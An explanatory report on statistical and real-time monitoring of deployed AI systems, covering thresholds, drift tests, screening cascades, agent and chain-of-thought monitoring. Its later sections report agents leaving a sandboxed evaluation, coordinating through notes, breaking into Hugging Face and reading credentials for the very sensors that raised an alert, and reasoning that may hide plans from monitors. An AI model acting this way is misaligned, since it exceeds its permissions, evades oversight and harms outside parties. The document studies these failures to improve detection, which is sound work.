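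The more contentious issue is whose costs to count. The office bears the cost of a false alarm, in staff time and phone calls, while the claimant bears most of the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs $2 and managers consider only the $18 they would spend correcting a wrong answer, the threshold is 10%. Including the claimant's losses raises the total cost of a miss to $198 and lowers the threshold to 1%.

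### Management's appetite for risk

Managers can also simply declare how much risk they will accept. According to NIST, organisations often base their risk tolerances on industry practice, their own values and legal requirements. The playbook recommends that they document how they set each tolerance, devote more oversight to systems with lower tolerances, and review the tolerances as monitoring produces new information. (NIST is updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards.) This advice on procedure is sensible, but the benefits office can't use it to choose between 1% and 0.1%.

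The playbook's treatment of residual risk may be more helpful. NIST defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, and recommends documenting it for the organisations that acquire a system and the people who use it. At 100,000 answers a day, a tolerance of 1% permits 365,000 materially wrong answers a year. Managers might reconsider that tolerance if they had to publish the yearly figure.

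They might also choose a tolerance that the assistant cannot meet on its own. If they allowed errors in 0.5% of the answers that claimants receive, an assistant with a true error rate of 0.6% would exceed the tolerance from the first day. The office would have to improve the assistant or set the threshold for individual answers strictly enough to withhold about a sixth of the wrong ones, which would also withhold some acceptable answers.

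### The base-rate problem

When a harm is rare, even a very good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the office also wants to catch answers that reveal another claimant's personal data, and that 10 of the day's 100,000 answers do so. Its classifier is right 99% of the time on both harmful and acceptable answers. On average, it catches 9.9 of the 10 harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 acceptable ones, or about 1,000. So only about 10 of the office's roughly 1,010 alerts are correct.

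In live traffic, only about 1% of the classifier's alerts are correct, because acceptable answers outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one, not because the classifier is faulty. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and acceptable answers, 99% of its alerts would be correct, and a vendor could truthfully advertise that figure. Overall accuracy is no better as a guide, since a program that never raised an alert would classify about 99.99% of answers correctly.

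Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed leak. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a missed leak does 99, withholding every flagged answer prevents about 980 units of harm (9.9 × 99) and causes about 1,000, so the office would do slightly better to ignore the classifier. If a missed leak does 999 units of harm, withholding the same answers prevents nearly 9,900 units and still causes about 1,000, so the office should clearly act on the alerts.

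To make half of the alerts correct while still catching nearly all the leaks, the office would need a false alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. It can raise the score at which the program acts, but then more leaks will get through. It can also run a second classifier on the flagged answers. If the second classifier is also right 99% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 10 false alarms and 9.8 correct alerts remain. But two classifiers trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and then the second would remove far fewer false alarms.

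### Calibration by risk control

Unlike the cost rule, risk control doesn't need accurate probabilities. It tests thresholds on labelled examples and chooses one that keeps a given error rate within a target. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply it to a monitor that follows a language model's output as it appears, whether word by word, one reasoning step at a time, or reply by reply in a conversation.

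At each step, the monitor receives a score, for example from a classifier, for how likely the output so far is to be safe. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold, λ, so a higher λ means more alarms. An output that is safe as a whole counts as a false alarm if its score falls below λ at any step.

To choose λ, the office collects n safe outputs, labelled by people and drawn from the same distribution as its live traffic, and picks a target false alarm rate, ε. It then takes the largest λ that satisfies

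n/(n + 1) × (share of the n examples flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

If the monitor flags k of the n examples, the left-hand side is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 safe examples and a target of 5%, (k + 1)/100 must be at most 0.05, so the monitor may flag at most 4 examples.

The formula adds one because the guarantee concerns the next output, which the office has not seen. Suppose the office ranks the 99 examples by the lowest score each one reaches and sets λ at the fifth-lowest, so that four fall below it. A new safe output is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below λ only if it lands in one of the bottom five, which has a probability of 5%. The office needs at least 19 safe examples, because with fewer, 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds 5% and no threshold qualifies.

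This method, called conformal risk control, keeps the false alarm rate within the target on average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn, but the office draws only one. With 99 examples and 4 flagged, the true false alarm rate will be above 5% for about 44% of possible calibration sets, and above 8% for about 9%.

If the office wants assurance about its own calibration set, it can use control with high probability. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate for each candidate threshold, then takes the largest λ whose bound is within the target. At 90% confidence, with 99 examples and a 5% target, the monitor may flag at most one of them. Such a cautious threshold catches fewer unsafe outputs. Schirmer and colleagues suggest it when a single violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples.

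A monitor that never raised an alarm would have a false alarm rate of zero but miss every unsafe output. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also reverse the procedure, calibrating on unsafe examples and taking the smallest λ that keeps the miss rate within its target. To their knowledge, no existing monitor for language models offered a guarantee on misses. The benefits office would have difficulty finding enough unsafe examples. A 5% target for misses requires at least 19, and if 10 answers in 100,000 leak personal data, caseworkers would have to read about 190,000 random answers to find that many. They could write artificial leaks instead, but the guarantee depends on the examples resembling leaks in live use.

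The office also has to consider the base rate when it chooses the target. A false alarm rate of 5% would mean about 5,000 false alarms a day. To keep them to about 100 a day, the office needs a target of 0.1% and at least 999 safe examples to calibrate the threshold.

### How well the calibrated thresholds worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested both versions of the threshold on three datasets. For MATH, a set of mathematical problems, they monitored two models while the models wrote out their solutions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%, so the monitor was tested at both a low and a high error rate. The other two datasets contain harmful exchanges with language models.

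They compared the thresholds with the e-valuator, a more complex monitor that Sadhuka and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains a separate estimator for each step and computes how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when that ratio exceeds one divided by the target (20 for a target of 5%). The "PAC" version (for "probably approximately correct") sets its limit using a further set of successful runs, which usually makes it less cautious. All the methods received the same scores.

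| Dataset | What counts as unsafe | Source of the score | Detection of unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | A wrong final answer | A model trained to check reasoning steps | Anytime e-valuator highest at low targets, but it broke its false alarm limit on Mistral |
| FineHarm | A harmful reply to a single request | A small model trained on this dataset's own examples | The calibrated thresholds highest, at close to 100% |
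| Anthropic Red Teaming | A conversation in which an attack succeeded | Llama Guard, a general safety classifier | PAC e-valuator highest, but detection stayed below 80% |

Both calibrated thresholds kept false alarms within their targets on all three datasets. The anytime e-valuator exceeded its limit in the Mistral experiment at targets of 5% and 10%. On MATH, the threshold that controls the average false-alarm rate caught more wrong answers than the high-probability version, as expected.

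The thresholds' clearest advantage was speed. On MATH, they raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution. The e-valuators caught more wrong solutions, but much later. The thresholds were also faster on the other two datasets. An early alarm can stop a harmful answer before the user has read all of it. But the delay is averaged over only the unsafe outputs that each method caught, so a method that misses the difficult cases can look faster than it is, which may explain some of the thresholds' lead on MATH.

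The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. In one test on MATH, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the step-checking model with the probabilities that Mistral assigned to its own words, which took almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false alarm target of about 30%, detection fell from over 90% to around 50%. Few services could accept even the better result, since the benefits office would receive some 30,000 false alarms a day at that target.

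Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor has every weakness of its score, including vulnerability to deliberate attack. They also point out that a single threshold doesn't account for how the score may change as an output gets longer, and suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each step. None of the experiments ran on live traffic, where the calibration examples can go out of date, just as a judge's can. If they do, the guarantee no longer holds, and the formula doesn't show that it has failed.

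### Harms that nobody foresaw

One objection to every method above is that a standard fixed in advance can't cover harms that nobody foresaw. Suppose the assistant begins to discourage claimants from appealing. It states the rules and deadlines correctly but adds that appeals are stressful and seldom succeed. If the office has defined a bad answer as one with a material error, these answers pass, and the error rate stays within its tolerance.

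*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* gives some support to the objection. It notes that emergent behaviour, attacks and unexpected uses can cause failures in deployment that earlier assessments did not anticipate. It also cites an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services, 38.3% of which were reported by people rather than automated monitors. That figure shows that monitors miss many incidents, but not that the harms were unforeseen, since a badly set threshold can also cause a monitor to miss a familiar fault.

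The standard can change over time. NIST recommends recalibrating tolerances, and the Chinese standard calls for updating keyword lists weekly and question banks monthly. Recalibration works well when a known harm becomes more common or more damaging. It does not help the discouraged claimants, because at any sensible threshold, a classifier that checks for errors in benefit rules will pass the answers that discouraged them.

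To find a new kind of harm, someone has to look without a fixed list. The office could have caseworkers read 100 random conversations a week and note anything that troubles them, even if it breaks no rule. If the assistant discourages appeals in 3% of conversations, the caseworkers have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example in the first week. At 0.1%, the chance is only about 10%, so the office would also need complaints and reports from outside. Once caseworkers have described the problem, the office can add it to the classifier's instructions, label examples, and calibrate a threshold for it. *Statement 37* recommends a similar feedback loop, with a decision matrix showing which component of the system to update.

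So the objection rules out a standard that an office writes once and never changes, but not the use of thresholds alongside open-ended review. Some claimants will still be harmed before anyone notices the pattern. Frequent revision also makes it tempting to raise the tolerance, because that is the easiest way to stop a stream of alerts. The office could require a written reason for any increase, and approval from someone who isn't responsible for keeping the assistant running.

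## Detecting a breach over time

A program can judge a single answer as soon as the assistant writes it, but it needs many answers to estimate an error rate, and the estimate varies from day to day. If the true rate stays at 1% and caseworkers review 1,000 random answers a day, they will find ten errors on an average day, but four on some days and sixteen on others. Every day, the program has to distinguish a real rise in the rate from chance variation.

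Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the office runs a daily test with a 5% false alarm rate. Over 30 days in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Over a year, the office should expect about 18 false alarms.

Pooling all the answers reviewed since launch and retesting the total each morning still raises the risk of a false alarm, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a process with a known average and computed a textbook lower bound on it that should be wrong at most 10% of the time. The bound met that limit when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed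 10%.

### Control charts

A control chart deals with repetition by making each daily test much stricter. Suppose the assistant's normal error rate is 1%. With 1,000 reviewed answers a day, the usual limit of three standard deviations is

0.01 + 3 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9%. The program sends an alert when caseworkers find 20 or more errors in a day. At a true rate of 1%, that happens by chance about once in 300 days.

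The drawback is a slow response to moderate rises. If the true rate goes up to 1.5%, caseworkers find 20 or more errors on only about one day in eight. The average wait for an alert is therefore eight days, in which the assistant gives about 4,000 more wrong answers than at 1%. The chance of two weeks passing without an alert is roughly one in six. If the office lowered the limit to two standard deviations, it would detect the rise on about one day in three, but it would also get a false alarm about every five weeks.

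These figures assume the normal rate is the same every day. If it is 0.7% on half of the days and 1.3% on the other half, perhaps because harder questions come in after a weekend, the average is still 1%, but the three-sigma chart raises an alarm about every seven weeks. The office would do better to estimate the limits from several months of its own daily counts than from the formula.

### Cumulative sums

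A control chart ignores yesterday's count. Five days with 14 to 17 errors each are more suspicious than one such day, yet none of them reaches the limit of 20. A cumulative sum (often shortened to CUSUM) carries the evidence forward:

S = max(0, previous S + today's errors − k)

The program raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. The office might set h at 12 and k at 12.5, which is halfway between the 10 errors a day it expects at the normal 1% rate and the 15 it expects at 1.5%. On average, S then falls by 2.5 a day at the normal rate until it reaches zero, its minimum, and rises by 2.5 a day at 1.5%.

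| Day | Errors found | Errors − 12.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The alarm comes on day five. By a standard approximation, a cumulative sum with these settings takes five or six days on average to detect a rise to 1.5%, and gives a false alarm about once in two years. So for a rise of this size, it is faster than the control chart and gives fewer false alarms.

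The cumulative sum isn't better for every rise. If the error rate jumps to 3%, the control chart has a 98% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. The cumulative sum, starting from zero, has about an 84% chance because it needs 25 errors. A rise to 1.2% produces about 12 errors a day, which is less than k, so the sum tends to fall and an alarm may take months. The office has to decide which rises matter before it chooses k. Since both methods use the same daily count, the office can run them together, though this causes somewhat more false alarms.

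### Confidence sequences

Both methods limit how often false alarms occur, but over a long enough period one is almost certain. Even the control chart, which averages one false alarm every 300 days, has about a 70% chance of producing one within a year. A confidence sequence offers a stronger guarantee. It is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a stated probability that every interval contains the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value each time someone computes it. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance of ever missing it is at most 5%, however often the office checks and whenever it stops.

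The obvious way to get such a guarantee is to divide the 5% among the daily tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two divisions. If each test gets half the share of the one before, the intervals never narrow, because the growing strictness cancels the benefit of more data. If each test's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number, the intervals do narrow, but the thirtieth test gets only about 0.003%. Both divisions waste evidence because they don't account for how close today's pooled total is to yesterday's.

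A more efficient method treats the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 1%. For each reviewed answer, her money grows by half if the answer is wrong and shrinks by about 0.5% if it is acceptable. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the bet is fair, since 0.01 × 1.5 + 0.99 × 0.995 is almost exactly 1. At any lower rate, she loses on average. By Ville's inequality, a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. If the program raises an alarm when she reaches $20, its chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%.

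With the five daily counts in the table, the gambler would have about $2, $9, $12, $80 and $238 on successive days, so the alarm would come on day four. To turn the bets into a confidence sequence, the program runs a similar bet against every possible error rate and keeps the rates for which she has never reached $20.

This example favors the method, because the rise came on the day the betting started. On an ordinary day with ten errors, the gambler loses more than 60% of her money. After ten such days she has less than a hundredth of a cent, and a rise to 1.5% would then take about 12 days to detect, instead of the three it takes from a fresh start. The cumulative sum avoids this problem by tracking almost the same quantity, the logarithm of her winnings, without letting it fall below zero. As a result, it doesn't have the lifetime guarantee.

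Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a compromise in which the monitor starts a new test at every time step and raises an alarm when any test does. If each test has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time between false alarms is at least 1,000 steps. This is probably the more useful guarantee for a service that will run for years.

### Harmful and harmless drift

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply confidence sequences to the error rate because drift in the inputs often does no harm. They call a shift harmful only if it raises the error rate, or another chosen measure of loss, by more than a set tolerance. A program that reported every change in claimants' questions would interrupt the office whenever a news story prompted a new kind of enquiry, even if the assistant answered it well.

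Their test needs labelled examples from before deployment and true labels for at least some live outputs. From the earlier examples it computes an upper bound, U, on the original error rate, and from the live ones a lower bound, L, that stays valid at every step. It raises an alarm when

L > U + tolerated increase

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the error probabilities allowed for the two bounds. The test assumes only that the labelled live outputs are independent and that the loss has a known maximum, as it does when a wrong answer scores 1 and an acceptable one scores 0. It makes no assumption about how the data change.

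Uncertainty about the original rate makes the test more cautious. The assistant's error rate before launch was 0.6%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.97%. If the office tolerates an increase of 0.4 percentage points, the test reports a breach only when the lower bound on the live rate exceeds 1.37%, rather than the 1% the office might expect. The test also works with a fixed limit, which suits the office better because its tolerance of 1% doesn't depend on past performance.

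In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network to read clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested for a ten-point rise in errors, repeating each test 50 times. Only shifting the digit's position was consistently harmful, though to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. In another experiment, a model listed possible labels for each photograph, and its lists were supposed to include the right one 90% of the time. They added three levels of fog to the photographs and counted a five-point drop in that rate as harmful. Only the thickest fog consistently caused such a drop. A person would have found it hard to predict either result from the inputs.

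They also tested a method that looks for any departure from a stable stream of data. It responded similarly to slow harmless drift and slow harmful drift, and consistently detected only abrupt changes. Its evidence of a change can even weaken over time, as the new conditions become normal. An office that compares this week's questions with last week's has a similar problem, because a slow drift looks small every week.

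*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), a later study of monitoring with a limited supply of labels, also does not count a change in inputs as a breach if the error rate stays within its limit. It cites a method that uses evidence of drift to decide how many outputs to audit. At the benefits office, a change in the mix of questions could likewise prompt caseworkers to review 2,000 answers that day instead of 1,000.

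### Monitoring with few labels or none

True labels are expensive, and for predictions about the future, such as whether a borrower will default, they may not be available for years. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that predicts from the input how large the first model's error will be. The second model can be fairly inaccurate, because it only has to rank risky inputs above safe ones. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cut-off on the predicted error that separates large errors from small ones. The program then tracks the share of live inputs whose predicted error is above the cut-off.

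The guarantee against false alarms now depends on the assumption that inputs the second model wrongly flags as risky do not, on average, become more common in live use than they were in the labelled data. Nobody can check this without live labels. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic tests.

They generated about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets by withholding part of the data during training and gradually reintroducing it. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the second model's predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. But the two methods defined harm differently. Given the true errors, the test for a larger share of big errors counted 2,971 shifts as harmful, while the test for a higher average error counted 1,218. An office that cares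 about its average error could get alarms from the first test when that average had barely changed.

In a more realistic test on US census data, Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict incomes in one state in 2014 and applied them to other states and later years. Only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, but it detected just 48% of the harmful shifts.

Prediction-powered risk monitoring, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, needs some true labels at every step but makes no assumption about the quality of the automatic judge. It builds a confidence sequence around the judge's error estimate, corrected against human labels as described earlier. The true labels must come from the same traffic as the unlabelled outputs. The false alarm guarantee has the same form as Podkopaev and Ramdas's. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm,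 and a stricter limit would lengthen detection delays.

The method also adjusts the judge's weight, using only past data so that the guarantee still holds. A poor judge gets little weight, because adding a judge's verdicts widens the range of values the estimate can take. The wider range loosens the bound, so an uninformative judge can delay the alarm.

In the exam-question experiment described earlier, the breach came at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. The adjusted weights brought it forward to step 509 with the weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. At one human label per step, the strongest judge saved about 80 of 530 labels, or 15%. In an image experiment, the error rate passed its limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 800 without the judge and step 760 with it. These savings are worthwhile, but most of the delay between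 breach and alarm remains.

Part of the delay arises because the method, like Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for changing data, tracks the running average error since monitoring began. In the exam-question experiment, the average took 80 steps to pass the limit after the questions became harder. A long good period at the benefits office would have a larger effect. If the assistant's error rate was 0.8% for 100 days and then rose to 1.5%, the running average would take 40 days to reach 1%, and the program would have no breach to detect until then. Zhang and colleagues say they are looking for persistent degradation, and that other methods test for a breach at each moment. For wrong advice on benefits, the office should prefer one of those methods or restart the average regularly.

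### Where the guarantees fail

The guarantees cover only chance variation in the labels, so the sample has to be random and caseworkers have to label every answer in it. Suppose busy caseworkers skip the longest 10% of answers, and 5% of those are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The true error rate is 1.04%, above the tolerance, but the labeled answers show 0.6%. Collecting more labels in the same way would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure.

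Delayed labels cause a different problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method works with them and keeps its false alarm guarantee, but it can't raise an alarm about errors that nobody has identified yet. If the office relied on benefit decisions for its labels, and those took six weeks, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 1.5% would produce about 21,000 extra wrong answers before the first relevant label arrived. The earliest labels may also be unrepresentative, because simple claims probably take less time to decide and the assistant may do better on them.

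A provider may also update the model without telling the office. The running average then combines two versions, and the old version's good record hides the new one's poor start. A model trained to predict the old version's errors may predict the new version's errors poorly. Naveed and colleagues list model changes among the causes of unexpected behaviour in live systems, and note that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its quality declines. The office could ask its provider for a version number with every answer and restart the test when the number changes, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. If each test is allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm and the model is updated monthly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year could reach 46%.

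None of these tests can detect a fault in a small group if they track only the overall average. If the assistant starts getting a tenth of the disability questions wrong, the expected number of errors in the daily sample rises only to 11.8, still below k, so the cumulative sum would tend to fall back to zero. A separate sum for the 20 or so disability answers in the sample, with k at 0.8 and h at 3, would usually raise an alarm within three or four days and give a false one less than once in 1,000 days. But if the office ran 50 such sums, for different topics and groups of claimants, it could get a false alarm every three weeks or so. It would have to set stricter limits for each sum or accept more investigations.

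Amoukou and colleagues give an example in which poor performance on a small group does become detectable. They took a photograph classifier that performs poorly on men with blond hair and made such photographs more common partway through the test. Their method detected the change soon after a version with true labels did. If the group had stayed the same size, the program would have had no rise to detect, however poorly the model performed on it.

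### Inferring the source of the risk

An alarm about a rate does not identify the cause. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a program that would estimate whether the risk comes from a system's data, hardware or model, and change the relevant component. The program predicts the system's next response, measures how improbable the actual response was, and updates a probability of elevated risk for each component. It can learn which patterns point to which cause from records of past incidents whose causes investigators found.

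In their example, an assistant for clinicians usually answers questions about drug combinations cautiously, but then says, confidently and without a source, that a combination needs no special monitoring. The program had estimated a 4% chance of such a response. It calculates the probability of elevated risk as 97.7% for the data, 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. It then disables a retrieval source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer.

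Banerjee and Raju made up these numbers to illustrate the calculation. They also prove theorems about false alarms, detection delay and staying within a risk budget, but each depends on conditions, such as accurate calibration, that they have not shown to hold for any deployed system. They report no experimental validation. Identifying the cause of the errors is the most doubtful part, since an outdated document and a faulty model update could produce the same wrong answer about housing support, and Banerjee and Raju concede that behaviour alone may not identify the cause. For now, the office would learn more from a dated log of changes to its documents, software and model versions, which staff could compare with the day the errors began to rise.

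## Screening outputs and agents' actions as they happen

A daily error rate comes too late to help the claimant who received a wrong answer this morning. To protect her, the program has to check individual outputs within seconds, before anyone acts on them.

AI laboratories screen outputs and agents' actions in real time on a large scale, mainly to prevent misuse. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released new models in 2025 with stronger protections, including real-time monitoring, after their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

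### One request through the screen

Suppose a nursing student asks an AI laboratory's chatbot why some bacteria survive antibiotics. Her question is harmless but close to a subject the laboratory restricts.

The first check is a classifier that scores the question before the chatbot starts to answer. OpenAI uses such a check to keep dangerous cybersecurity tasks from reaching the models it offers customers. Checking the input takes little computation, because most questions are short and a blocked question needs no answer. But the classifier has to predict what the answer will contain. If the laboratory used only this check, it would have to turn away many students or rely on the chatbot to handle every borderline question.

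The second check examines the answer while the chatbot is writing it. Schirmer and colleagues note that many existing safeguards examine only finished outputs. When the score crosses the threshold, the program can halt the answer, run a more accurate classifier, ask a person to look, or hand the request to another model. If the program checks every 50 words and displays the text immediately, the student can read up to 50 harmful words before the check that catches them. Holding back each block until it passes the check avoids this but makes every user wait briefly.

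The laboratory can also keep a record of the exchange and review it later, since some misuse is visible only across several requests. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and an attacker who succeeded on the tenth would have left nine failures in the log. A program that checks each request separately does not take those failures into account. A review of the whole account would find them, but too late to block the answer that got through.

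Developers combine such checks because each one is imperfect, a strategy called defence in depth. If three checks each miss 10% of harmful answers, 0.1% get past all three when their mistakes are independent, but up to 10% do when the checks tend to miss the same ones. Laboratories have little evidence about which case is closer to the truth, and Bengio and colleagues describe important gaps in knowledge about how safeguards perform in real use.

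### What a two-stage screen costs

Checking an answer as it appears can be expensive because, as Schirmer and colleagues point out, a separate checking model has to run alongside the chatbot at every step. If the two models were the same size, the check could roughly double the computing cost.

A cascade reduces this cost. A cheap classifier checks all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one, so the average added cost is

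cost of cheap check + share passed on × cost of expensive check

Suppose the first check adds 1% to the compute needed for an answer, the second adds 30%, and the first sends 4% of the traffic to the second. The cascade adds 1% + 0.04 × 30%, or 2.2%. Running the second check on everything would add 30%.

The two classifiers need different thresholds. A false alarm by the first, which uses less computing power, wastes only a little computing, since the user gets a refusal only if the second agrees. But if the first misses a harmful answer, the second never checks it. The laboratory should therefore set the first threshold to catch nearly everything and accept many false alarms. If the first classifier catches 99% of harmful answers and the second catches 95% of those passed to it, the cascade catches 94%. If the first catches only 80%, the cascade catches 76%, and even a perfect second classifier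 could raise that only to 80%.

Wrongful refusals also depend on both stages. If the first classifier sends 4% of acceptable answers to the second, and the second wrongly rejects 1% of those, 40 users in 100,000 get an undeserved refusal. The 1% is probably optimistic, because the second classifier receives only the answers that look harmful. At 5%, the number rises to 200. The refusals would also be concentrated among people like the nursing student. If 500 of the 100,000 questions are about microbes and all 200 refusals fall on them, the overall rate is 0.2%, but 40% of the people who ask about microbes are turned away.

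The cheapest first stage would use numbers that the chatbot already computes. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, a model's own word probabilities identified only about half of its wrong solutions, even with a false alarm rate of 30%. With a first stage that performed like this, half the bad outputs would never reach the expensive classifier, but 30% of the acceptable ones would, adding about 9% to the cost of an average answer. Developers can look for a better signal in the model's internal computations, which Bengio and colleagues list among the things a monitor can examine.

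### Why agents need a different unit of monitoring

Suppose the benefits office lets its assistant open claim files, send letters and change the status of a claim. A manager asks the new agent to clear the list of overdue claims. Under the office's rules, asking a claimant for more evidence pauses the deadline on her claim. Each such letter is permitted, and a caseworker who checked one would approve it. But if the agent sends the letter to all 3,000 claimants on the list, none of the claims is overdue any more, even though the office hasn't decided any of them. A monitor that scores one action at a time would miss this, because each letter is acceptable on its own.

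OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not covered, and the company suspended access to it. Many controls on AI assistants block or approve individual actions, but OpenAI concluded that for work lasting hours or days, a monitor also has to assess where the whole sequence of actions is leading. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long sessions. The office's agent might therefore have lost track of a restriction by its thousandth action, which is a good reason to give the monitor the original instructions at every check.

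False alarms accumulate over separate actions, as they do over daily tests. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 acceptable actions, a session of 2,000 such actions has about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm.

Reading the whole session takes more computation, however. A monitor that rereads the full record after each of 2,000 actions reads about 2 million actions. Rereading only after every 50 actions cuts the total to 41,000, but the agent can then take up to 49 more actions after a harmful one before the next check. The monitor could instead read a running summary, though the summary may leave out an important detail.

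OpenAI's monitor reviews the growing record of an agent's session for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and decides whether to continue. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity.

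That result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI gave no counts or false alarm rate, the tasks came from failures it had already studied, and the replayed sessions did not always repeat the original misbehaviour. The severity ratings are also debatable. In one "low-severity" miss, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to end. The command timed out before it could take effect, but it might have done harm if it had worked. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence of this because the monitor would also raise no alert for anything it missed.

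Checks on single actions are still useful for steps that are plainly dangerous. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions before they run. It can block an action or ask the user to confirm it. This is a kind of cascade, since routine actions skip the compute-intensive check.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads this text may find a plan before the agent has carried out any of it. The reasoning can also distinguish actions that look identical from outside. If the benefits agent asks a claimant for evidence because her file lacks a payslip, its reasoning will probably mention the payslip. If the reasoning instead mentions stopping the clock, the monitor can send an alert at the first letter instead of waiting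 for a suspicious number of them.

OpenAI's monitors examine the agent's written reasoning together with its actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. But the reasoning may not reveal what the agent plans to do. Gizmodo reports that a 2025 paper, whose authors included several OpenAI researchers, described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile".

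Suppose a model's reasoning reveals 90% of its harmful plans and the monitor recognises 95% of those, so that it misses 14.5% of harmful plans overall. If the reasoning of a new version reveals only 60% of them, the miss rate rises to 43%. The number of correct alerts falls by a third, although the model behaves no better. A firm that looked only at its alerts could mistake this for an improvement.

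### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation, in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in test software. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model was also involved.

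The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from a longer technical report OpenAI published the same day in August. The "message board" was a set of notes the agents left for one another in an internal software store.

| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant this was |
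| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | A monitoring alert followed an outage of the software store | Staff took the store offline and rebuilt it; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI reports no alert of its own | The agents attacked Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
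| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity with internal credentials | Staff began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and made its involvement public on July 21 |

About eight days passed between the agents' first access to confidential data at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to them. The response on July 19 was quicker, but less than three hours after the alert, the agents still had time to read 956 secrets, such as stored keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own systems. These included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert.

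All the alerts came from tools that monitor computers and networks, not from a program that read what the agents were writing. Network signals are ambiguous during a hacking test, because scanning a network may look like part of the task. That may explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes failures both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

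### What OpenAI had not monitored

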